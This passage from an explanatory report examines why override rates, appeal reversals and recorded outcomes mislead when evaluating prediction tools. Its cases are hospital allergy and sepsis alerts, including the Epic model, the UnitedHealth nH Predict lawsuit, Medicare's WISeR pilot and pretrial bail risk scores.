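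Masud and colleagues found probable false alarms without relying on the doctors' decisions, by comparing each allergy alert with the hospital's records of drugs the patient had received. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52% of alerts, the patient had received it after the allergy was on file. Only 9.7% of alerts concerned the exact drug listed as the allergen, and most of the others were for a different drug in the same class.

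The 52% is the better estimate of false alarms, because a dose given before the allergy entry may have caused the reaction. Even that estimate relies on the assumption that patients who received the drug tolerated it, and the team didn't check for reactions. But for 56% of the alerts, the patient received the drug again under a later order, which would be surprising if many had reacted badly.

The overrides alone would not have identified these alerts. Doctors overrode 98.9% of the alerts for patients who had received the drug before and 98.8% for patients who hadn't. They also overrode 98.5% of the alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions.

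In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025) studied 2,361 alerts for patients whose genes make them break down certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 62.6% of the alerts overall. They accepted 96.1% if the patient had never been prescribed such a drug, but only 25.1% if the last prescription was less than 409 days old. Massmann and colleagues therefore propose that the alerts take recent prescriptions into account. But the overridden alerts may still have been right, because these drugs can cause stomach bleeding after long use, even in patients who have had no trouble so far.

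High acceptance doesn't prove accuracy either. The painkiller alert removed the drug by default, so accepting it took little effort. How strictly an alert is enforced may affect acceptance even more. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. The stronger alerts may have concerned more serious problems, but making the reminders mandatory would probably increase compliance without making them more accurate.

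### When a correct alarm looks false

Other hospital software predicts which patients will get worse. Many of these models predict sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hospitals can audit such a model against patient outcomes by calculating its precision, the share of flagged patients who later developed sepsis.

A hospital alarm is meant to change the outcome, which can make the model behind it look less accurate. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without treatment. Staff respond quickly and prevent 30 of those deteriorations. The hospital records only 10, so the model's measured precision is 10% instead of 40%. If staff stop responding to the alarms, all 40 patients deteriorate and the measured precision rises to 40%.

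Treatment also makes the model's sensitivity look lower than it is. Suppose another 20 patients deteriorate without an alarm. The model flagged 40 of the 60 patients in danger, so its true sensitivity is 67%. But the record contains only 30 deteriorations, 10 of them flagged, so its sensitivity appears to be 33%. A developer who retrained the model on this record would teach it that patients like the 30 who were treated in time are safe without treatment.

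Because a hospital has an outcome for every patient, it is easy to overlook that treatment may have changed some of those outcomes. The missing information is more obvious to a lender, who never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Predictions that come true because doctors believe them

Treatment decisions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients will die even with intensive treatment, so doctors withhold it. With treatment, 40 of them would have survived, but only 5 survive without it. The hospital records 95 deaths and concludes that the model was right 95% of the time. Its true precision was 60%, and 35 patients died because doctors acted on its predictions.

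van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show mathematically that a model can harm patients in this way and still distinguish well between those who live and those who die. A hospital that checks only whether the predictions remain accurate would keep using it.

They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not been useful for their decisions. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the bad outcome. If that holds both before and after, patients at each level of predicted risk fare just as they did before. A successful sepsis alarm's predictions should therefore look too pessimistic once doctors act on them.

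Sepsis models are also hard to judge because the usual definition of sepsis depends on what doctors do. Researchers commonly use the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. In hospital data, a suspected infection means that someone took a culture, such as a blood sample to test for bacteria, and gave antibiotics. An alarm can prompt a doctor to do both for a patient with failing kidneys and no infection. The patient then counts as a sepsis case, and the false alarm counts as correct.

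### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018. A 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays found the model much less effective than the hospital's doctors had expected. The model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute notes that the researchers used official diagnostic criteria, while Epic had defined sepsis by the treatment patients received.

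Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, asked whether the model had warned doctors of anything they didn't already suspect. The model calculated a new score every 20 minutes, partly from the patient's records, which can include doctors' own orders. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score may rise in response and set off an alarm that is correct but useless.

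The team examined 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took the model's highest score in each stay and repeated the analysis with only the scores from before certain events. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

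- With every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62.
- With only the scores from before doctors had ordered fluids, antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (which can reveal that organs are short of oxygen), it was 0.47.

In the last analysis, 5% of the alarms were correct, about what the hospital would have got by flagging patients at random. In 85% of the cases, doctors had acted before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

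The model may not have been as bad as the 0.47 suggests. Patients who developed sepsis typically did so within hours, so they had few scores before the cut-off. Some patients without sepsis had days of scores, so they had more chances of a high one. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model under different workflows and published findings of positive effects on patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*.

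One such study reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced the alerts. But it compared two periods, and the hospital may have started diagnosing milder cases in the second, which would lower the death rate among sepsis patients even if care did not improve.

The first version did poorly elsewhere too. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023 (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). Within a six-hour window, it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

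#### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital system trains on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems where its alerts were live. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, where the computer stored the scores without showing them to clinicians.

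| Study | Version | Scores counted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Kamran and colleagues | 1 | Before doctors acted | 0.47 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before sepsis criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | Before doctors acted | 0.80–0.90 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before sepsis criteria | 0.89 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before cultures or antibiotics | No drop |
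| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | Before a lactate test | 0.75 |

The new version is clearly better. In Wong and colleagues' study, the old version ran in the background on the same patients and scored 0.65 to 0.84. The new one also keeps nearly all of its accuracy when the researchers count only scores from before doctors acted, except in the lactate analysis. That exception is hard to interpret because a measure of the model's precision rose there from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the analysis covered patients among whom sepsis was more common and harder to tell apart from other illnesses.

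Wong and colleagues acknowledge that live alerts may have led doctors to order more cultures and antibiotics, which would have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version went live, but this is only partly reassuring. Alerts could have prevented some cases and added others, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The silent study is better evidence because its scores were hidden and couldn't influence care. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases in both studies, 20% of flagged patients in the silent study had sepsis, within the live study's range of 13% to 26%. The hospitals differ, but the similarity suggests that the live alerts didn't distort the results much.

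Most alarms are still false, and the headline figures exclude some of the sepsis cases the new version misses. It can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria before then. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

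Measured accuracy still depends on how sepsis is defined and how the scores are evaluated. Dutta and colleagues found 5,832 sepsis cases under the Sepsis-3 definition but only 2,366 under the one Medicare uses to assess hospitals, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in two ways on the same 31,951 hospital stays. The AUROC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when every score was treated as a separate prediction. The second figure is closer to what a nurse experiences when deciding whether the current score means anything.

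### Withholding alerts at random

Running a model silently works before launch, but it helps no one during the test and can't show whether the model deteriorates later. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently but couldn't, because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

A hospital can instead keep the alerts on but hide a few at random. In the earlier example, 40 of every 100 flagged patients would deteriorate if untreated, and 10 do when staff see the alert. Suppose that without the alert, doctors notice the danger in time to save 15 of the 40. If the hospital hides the alert for 100 randomly chosen flagged patients, 25 will deteriorate.

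Hiding alarms measures the risk of deterioration under ordinary care, here 25%. Measuring the 40% risk without treatment would require withholding treatment. The difference between 25% with alarms hidden and 10% with alarms shown is the share of patients the alarm saves from deteriorating. If 100 alarms are hidden, about 15 patients deteriorate who would otherwise have been fine, and the 95% confidence interval for the 25% still runs from about 18% to 34%. Such a test is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the alarm helps, or when a delay does little harm.

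High blood pressure allows for some delay in treatment. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 15 primary care clinics of an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. The researchers randomly assigned doctors either to see the alerts or to have them triggered but hidden. Assigning doctors instead of patients prevented a doctor from learning the advice from one patient's alert and applying it to a patient whose alert was hidden.

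Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts they saw and postponed another 14.6%, yet patients received the recommended orders in 49.9% of cases when doctors saw the alerts and 34.6% when they didn't. Blood pressure also improved more when doctors saw the alerts. A manager who looked only at the overrides and postponements might have switched the alerts off. The alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the chart, which was often too early to decide, and the most common reason for an override was that the doctor would measure the blood pressure again. Many doctors apparently took the advice later in the visit.

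The Alabama allergy alerts would be good candidates for a similar trial. Doctors already override 98.9% of them, so hiding a random sample of alerts for patients who have received the drug since the allergy entry would change few prescriptions. Researchers could then check whether those few changes affected patients' outcomes.

### Learning from untreated patients

If a hospital won't hide any alarms, it can limit its analysis to patients whom doctors didn't treat, since treatment can't have changed their outcomes. But doctors choose whom to treat, so the untreated patients may not be representative of all patients.

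Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients. Half of them look very ill, and 60% of those would deteriorate without treatment. The other half look better, and 20% of those would. The model's precision is therefore 40%. Doctors treat 400 of the patients who look very ill and 100 of the others. Of the 500 untreated patients, 60 who look very ill and 80 others deteriorate, so precision appears to be 28% when measured on untreated patients alone.

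Statisticians can correct this by modelling the doctors' decisions. Only 100 of the 500 very ill patients went untreated, so each untreated patient in that group counts as five. Each untreated patient in the other group counts as 1.25. The estimated number of deteriorations is then 60 × 5 + 80 × 1.25 = 400, which gives the correct 40%.

This requires no experiment, but it works only if the hospital recorded whatever led doctors to treat some patients and not others. If doctors decided to treat a patient because his skin looked grey and nobody wrote that down, the statistician can't separate the two groups and gets 28% again.

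*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng and colleagues, 2022) studies how to detect when a model starts to get worse under these conditions. Simply tracking the untreated patients can set off false alarms, because the mix of untreated patients changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. The paper shows that the method can still work if the hospital compares predictions with outcomes among similar patients. Treatment must also be unrelated to the remaining differences in risk, or the bias in who gets treated must stay constant over time.

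The simulations also show that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. The more flagged patients doctors treat, the fewer untreated ones remain whose outcomes could reveal the model's errors. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, no statistical correction can show how many of those patients needed treatment.

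## Health insurance: denials reversed on appeal

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for care, the patient can appeal. Staff at the insurer, and sometimes a judge, then review the case and uphold or reverse the denial. The reversal rate is the share of appealed denials that they reverse. It seems to be better evidence than a doctor's click on an alert, because someone is supposed to reconsider the case first, but it covers only the denials that patients appeal. Even so, the plaintiffs in the best-known lawsuit over AI in health insurance present a reversal rate as a "90% error rate".

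The lawsuit is about nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It comes from naviHealth, which the insurer UnitedHealth bought in 2020. naviHealth manages care after hospital for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to Medicare, the government's insurance for older Americans. The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of six million earlier patients. It then predicts, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy.

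### Two accounts of how UnitedHealth used the tool

Both sides agree that naviHealth's care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, used the predictions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a modest role for the predictions. Coordinators use them to plan a patient's discharge, for example by arranging care at home, and to help set dates for reviewing whether the patient still needs the facility. At a review, a coordinator can approve more days but can't refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors, who apply Medicare's rules to each patient and, according to UnitedHealth, never rely on nH Predict to deny care.

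The plaintiffs, the estates of patients Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, allege in their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) that the tool made the decisions. They say UnitedHealth ended coverage when the tool predicted that a patient should be ready to leave, and disciplined and fired employees who departed from its predictions. They repeat the allegation in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), arguing that UnitedHealth describes the predictions as recommendations but doesn't let staff deviate from them.

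The tool could affect denials even if UnitedHealth's account is accurate. If a prediction leads a coordinator to review a patient on day 14 instead of day 20, a medical director may end coverage six days sooner without seeing the prediction.

### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs say in the first paragraph of the complaint that UnitedHealth knows its model has a 90% error rate. In paragraph 38 they give their basis, alleging that insurers' appeal staff or federal judges reverse more than 90% of denials. They allege this "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. The figure can't apply to all denials, because the plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

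Suppose an insurer denies 100,000 claims, and patients appeal 200 of the denials (0.2%) and win 180 of the appeals (90%). If every appeal ends with the right decision, 180 of those denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 99,800, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of them were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

The 0.2% is a poor fit for Medicare Advantage because the plaintiffs took it from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces. Medicare Advantage patients appeal more often. In 2023 they appealed about 12% of refusals of prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to Center for Medicare Advocacy figures reported in Pain News Network's *Medicare Pilot Program Will Use AI*.

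The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published figures for nursing facilities in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026). In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests to admit a patient to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed.

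The same calculation gives a range for each set of figures:

| | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Possible share of denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs' figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% to 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 10% to 98% |
| Nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

More appeals raise the bottom of the range a lot but barely lower the top, because nearly all the appeals succeed. Still, insurers reversed at least 17% of the nursing-facility denials, or about 2% of all requests for admission.

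The same report also weakens the case against nH Predict in particular. naviHealth handled half of the requests, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. But UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's coordinators stopped using nH Predict for any part of prior authorisation in May 2023, more than a year earlier. If that's true, the 97% rate arose without the tool, so the complaint's 90% rate is no evidence that the tool was to blame.

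### Who appeals, and why insurers give way

Appealed denials may be wrong more often than the rest, because a doctor who thinks a denial is absurd is more likely to help the patient fight it. Suppose 300 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal 40% of the wrong ones but only 2% of the right ones. If the appeals staff always decide correctly, they reverse 120 of the 134 appealed denials, or about 90%, although only 30% of all denials were wrong.

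The reversal rate may also understate the error rate, because patients may be less likely to appeal wrong denials than justified ones. The plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth counts on its patients being too ill, too poor or too poorly informed to appeal. The sickest patients may have the strongest cases and the least energy to pursue them, while a healthier patient with a determined family may appeal a justified denial. If patients appeal 5% of the wrong denials and 20% of the justified ones, the reversal rate in the example falls to 10%, although the error rate is still 30%.

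A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, complained that the inspector general had ignored denials for missing documents and other administrative reasons, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. If a hospital forgets to send a therapist's notes, an insurer may reasonably refuse the request and then approve it once the notes arrive. The patient needed the care all along, even though the evidence the insurer had at first justified the denial. Anyone who reports an error rate has to decide whether to count such a denial as an error.

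LeadingAge's *New OIG findings underscore barriers to SNF care in Medicare Advantage* takes the opposite view. The association, which represents care providers, sees the high success rate on appeal as a sign that the first decisions were often wrong and delayed care needlessly. That may be so, but the reversal rates look odd as a measure of how often insurers are wrong. Insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term acute care hospitals, which treat very ill patients for long periods, and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities. Yet they had denied a far larger share of those requests than of nursing-facility requests. UnitedHealth, for example, denied 71% and 66%, respectively. Insurers may judge nursing-facility requests much less accurately than the others, or they may reverse denials more readily when the care is cheaper.

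UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing-facility denials. When nearly every appeal succeeds, the results can't be used to separate good denials from bad ones, just as doctors' overrides of 98.9% of allergy alerts reveal little about which alerts are false. An upheld denial can also be wrong. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his care from 1 July and stopped on 20 July, and his family appealed and lost. His case counts as a correct denial in a reversal rate, although the lawsuit disputes that the denial was correct.

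### A wrong denial is not a wrong prediction

nH Predict predicts how long similar patients stay, not whether Medicare's rules entitle a patient to more care, so even a true error rate for denials wouldn't be the tool's error rate. Suppose patients with a certain kind of fracture need 17 days on average, and half of them need longer. A prediction of 17 days is then as good as a single number can be, but an insurer that stopped paying on day 17 for everyone would still cut off half of these patients too early. Those denials would be wrong because of how the insurer used the prediction.

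The tool can also be wrong without anyone appealing. If it predicts 30 days for a patient who recovers in 20, the patient goes home and has no denial to appeal.

Comparing predicted stays with actual ones is not a valid test of accuracy if the prediction influences when the insurer stops paying. Patients who can't afford to stay will leave on about the predicted day, so the prediction will look accurate even if they needed to stay longer. The same problem arises when doctors withhold treatment from patients whom a model expects to die, because withholding treatment makes death more likely.

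#### The alleged 1% target

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected. They cite an investigation by the news site STAT. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, so such a target would make sense only as an average over many patients. Coordinators could then let one patient stay five days longer than predicted if another left five days early. But if the tool underestimated every stay by three days, they couldn't add those days without missing the target.

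If the target existed, the coordinators' agreement with nH Predict is very weak evidence of how accurate the tool is. Employees who risk their jobs by departing from a prediction will rarely do so, whether the prediction is good or bad. Their detection rate and false-rejection rate would both be close to zero, so their override rate would be too, however often the tool was wrong.

UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set review dates and that only doctors can deny care. It also opposed handing over records of employees' pay and discipline, arguing that the records were irrelevant to the case.

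#### Denials and patients' health

The plaintiffs also point to a US Senate investigation, which found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. This suggests that something changed when naviHealth took over in July 2019, but naviHealth brought new staff and procedures as well as a new tool. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, which also provide this care. A higher denial rate could mean more wrong denials or fewer unnecessary stays.

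Some evidence suggests that some nursing facility stays were unnecessary. *The AIgorithm That Said No* (Dinerstein, 2026) describes a peer-reviewed study that linked nH Predict to a 13% fall in post-hospital care. Patients were about as likely to enter a nursing facility as before, but the share who stayed longer than 30 days fell by 56%. Stays shortened most in for-profit facilities, which have more reason to keep patients longer than necessary. The study found no rise in deaths or hospital readmissions, and its author concluded that the algorithm had reduced relatively low-value care.

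This is better evidence than the reversal rate because it includes patients who never appealed. But it doesn't rule out that the tool harmed patients, because deaths and readmissions wouldn't reveal a patient who went home unable to climb the stairs, or one whose family paid for another two weeks of care. An average can also hide harm to some patients if others were better off at home.

### What the lawsuit can settle

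The court may never need to decide how accurate nH Predict is. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims go ahead, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would decide what to cover. That depends on how the company used the tool, not on how accurate the tool was.

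The latest major ruling on evidence reflects this. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to produce:

- documents about how the company developed and used nH Predict, and what it was meant to achieve;
- evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital, back to November 2017;
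- records of the company's AI review board concerning the tool;
- the names and contact details of the medical directors and coordinators who helped decide to end coverage for 300 members of the proposed class.

UnitedHealth didn't have to hand over the tool's source code, data or rules, or the medical guidelines behind it. Elkins also refused, as too broad, the plaintiffs' request for documents about whether the tool met accepted medical standards. The employee records could show whether the 1% target existed and what happened to people who missed it. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* points out that documents from this stage of a case generally stay private, so the public may not see them.

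On 1 September, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the lawsuit and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The company had asked to add a defence that generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high. They had opposed the amendment in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), which also mentions that the request to certify the case as a class action had not yet been filed.

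### Reversal rates that insurers publish

Patients can now look up some of these numbers without a lawsuit. Since 31 March 2026, CMS, which runs Medicare, has required insurers covered by its rules to publish figures on prior authorisation, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims*. The article reports that some insurers' reversal rates are nearly twice those of others. It advises people who recommend plans to weigh approval and denial rates as heavily as premiums.

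Reversal rates would be a bad basis for choosing a plan. Suppose two insurers each wrongly deny 1,000 requests, and each receives 200 appeals against those denials. The first reverses 180 and the second reverses 90, so their reversal rates are 90% and 45%. The second insurer appears half as error-prone, but its patients are worse off because it upheld 110 wrongful denials on appeal and the first upheld only 20.

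An insurer's overall reversal rate also depends on the mix of services under appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage insurers deny prior authorization requests for post acute care* counts nearly 53 million prior-authorisation decisions in 2024 and finds that insurers deny care after a hospital stay much more often than other care. Suppose two insurers both match the inspector general's averages, reversing 95% of appealed nursing-facility denials and 43% of appealed rehabilitation-facility denials. If nursing facilities account for 80% of the first insurer's appeals and 20% of the second's, and rehabilitation facilities for the rest, their combined reversal rates would be 85% and 53%, even though they reverse each kind of denial at the same rate.

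The inspector general recommended that CMS regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. These data would allow fairer comparisons, but they wouldn't show whether the denials that nobody appealed were right.

### WISeR: paying contractors for what Medicare doesn't spend

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when CMS began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* reports that the pilot covers 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections for back pain. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

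According to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, CMS pays AI companies a share of the money Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim. To discourage wrongful denials, CMS requires a clinician to review each denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. Companies that do badly on quality measures also earn less.

The penalty for losing an appeal counts only reversed denials as errors, so it leaves out every wrong denial that nobody challenges. Suppose a company wrongly denies 100 requests, and patients appeal 12 of them, about the rate in Medicare Advantage, and win every time. The company loses its payment for those 12 cases, but if the other 88 patients give up, it still gets its share of the savings from their denials.

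Some patients may not have known that they could appeal. In February, CMS wrote to Zyter, the contractor in Arizona, after learning that it had sent no decision letters to patients or providers. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a letter, some for as long as 23 days, though it was supposed to decide within three. In March, CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that some of its letters were blank or incomplete, and questioned its pattern of denials. People who never receive a decision, or can't tell from the letter why they were denied, will find it harder to appeal, so these failures can keep a contractor's number of reversals low.

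Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a rushed start and said they hadn't affected its clinical reviews.

The letters became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for them. The group had earlier obtained about 1,000 other pages, which Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, describes as evidence of widespread delays and denials, with reports of harm to patients. Hanson is more cautious about the contractors' letters, which don't establish that anyone lost necessary care.

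Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota found that use of the affected services dropped as soon as the pilot began (Brown University, *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). Part of the drop may have come from doctors who didn't think a request was worth the trouble. Their patients would appear in neither the denials nor the reversals. Some of those patients probably didn't need the treatment, as CMS hoped, but others may have, and appeals data can't identify them.

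### Checking a random sample of denials

Appeals leave out most denials, but an independent review doesn't have to. In 2022 the HHS inspector general reported on a random sample of prior-authorisation denials by Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% met Medicare's rules, so the insurers should have approved them. Dinerstein mentions an earlier report by the same office in which insurers had reversed about 75% of their denials on appeal. Anyone who had used that reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated it nearly sixfold. (Dinerstein warns against this mistake, then makes it in a footnote that calls an 80% reversal rate the algorithm's error rate.)

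The 13% also casts doubt on whether every reversal corrected an error. In 2023 patients appealed about 12% of denials and won at least 80% of the time, so insurers reversed about 10% of all denials. If 13% of denials were still wrong in 2023 and every reversal corrected a real error, patients must have appealed about three-quarters of the wrong denials and only 3% of the right ones. Few patients could judge Medicare's rules that accurately. It seems more likely that insurers reversed many denials because they received new documents or simply gave in.

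The inspector general's 13% covers many insurers and services, so it isn't an error rate for nH Predict. But the same method would work for UnitedHealth's nursing-facility decisions. Independent doctors would judge a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed, without knowing how any appeal ended. They would first use only the file the insurer had at the time, and then add everything that became available later. The difference between the two results would show how many denials were wrong only because documents were missing. At least two doctors should judge each case, because experts often disagree about how much care a patient needs.

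A few hundred cases would be enough to estimate the share of denials that were wrong. If the doctors found 90 wrong denials in a random sample of 300, the true share would probably be between 25% and 35%. Based on the plaintiffs' figures, it could be anywhere between 0.18% and 99.98%.

UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs records from a random sample of class members and never got an answer. The 300 members in the court's order could serve the same purpose, but only if the parties choose them at random and obtain both their medical files and the names of their reviewers.

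The doctors should also check a sample of approvals, because nobody appeals an approval of care they didn't need. To test nH Predict itself, the doctors would estimate how many days of care each patient in both samples needed, without first seeing the tool's prediction. Comparing their estimates with the predictions would show whether the tool predicts too few days, regardless of how UnitedHealth's staff used it.

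CMS could also use random samples in WISeR. If it reduced a contractor's pay according to the share of wrong denials in the sample, the contractor would lose money for wrongly denying care even to patients who never appeal.

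## Bail: judges who override a risk score

Independent doctors can reread a patient's file and decide whether an insurer should have paid, but no file shows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court if released. Researchers have tried to infer this from other judges' decisions.

After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge can release the defendant, set bail (money the defendant must pay before release) or order detention. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which uses facts such as age and criminal record to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Either event counts here as a failure. The score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge can override.

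*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the most detailed study of these overrides. It covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The city used a simple points system that recommended detaining about the riskiest 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of those defendants. They also detained 12% of the people the system recommended releasing, often by setting bail that the defendant didn't pay. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

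### Outcomes that exist only for released defendants

A court learns whether a defendant fails only if the judge releases them. In just over half of the overrides in this city, the judge jailed someone against the recommendation, so nobody can check whether that person would have failed.

Overrides in which the judge released the defendant are also hard to interpret. The study's figures imply that about 29% of defendants released against the recommendation failed, compared with about 14% of those released in line with it. If every release without a failure counts as a correct override, about 71% of these overrides were correct, but a judge who chose which high-risk defendants to release at random might do about as well, because most of them may not fail anyway.

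Comparing the score with the outcomes of released defendants is also biased, because of selective labels. A judge who jails the right people keeps them out of the data, as the careful loan officers did with likely defaulters, and this makes the score look better than it is.

A bad judge, by contrast, makes the score look worse than it is. Suppose a score rates 800 defendants as low-risk, and 100 of them (12.5%) would fail if released. If the judge detains 100 people from this group who would not have failed, 100 of the remaining 700 fail (14.3%). Researchers can correct the bias only if they know how good the judge is, which is part of what they want to find out.

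### Contraction: starting from a lenient judge

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a way around this called contraction. It starts with a judge who releases almost everyone, because that judge's cases have few missing outcomes. It then shrinks the group of released defendants on paper:

1. Take a lenient judge who released 900 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 150 failed.
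2. Rank those 900 by the model's risk score.
3. Pretend that the judge had also detained the 100 with the highest scores. The records show that 40 of them failed.
4. Count what remains, which is 800 released defendants and 110 failures.
5. Compare this with judges who really do release 80% of defendants.

If those stricter judges have 130 failures per 1,000 defendants, the model was better than they were at choosing which extra people to detain. The calculation doesn't require outcomes for people who stayed in jail.

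This comparison requires defendants to be assigned to judges roughly at random. If the lenient judge mostly sees shoplifters, the 110 failures will reflect the easy cases, and the result will be wrongly credited to the model. Many courts come close to random assignment because judges take turns. In the mid-Atlantic city, the court ran day and night with judges on a rota, and some judges worked mainly nights or weekends. Angelova and colleagues therefore adjusted for the shift and the time period when they compared judges.

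The lenient judge must also have decided many cases. With 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 110 failures runs from about 91 to 129, so a gap of 20 failures is barely distinguishable from chance. A judge who releases 90% of defendants can't be used to test what would happen at a release rate of 95%.

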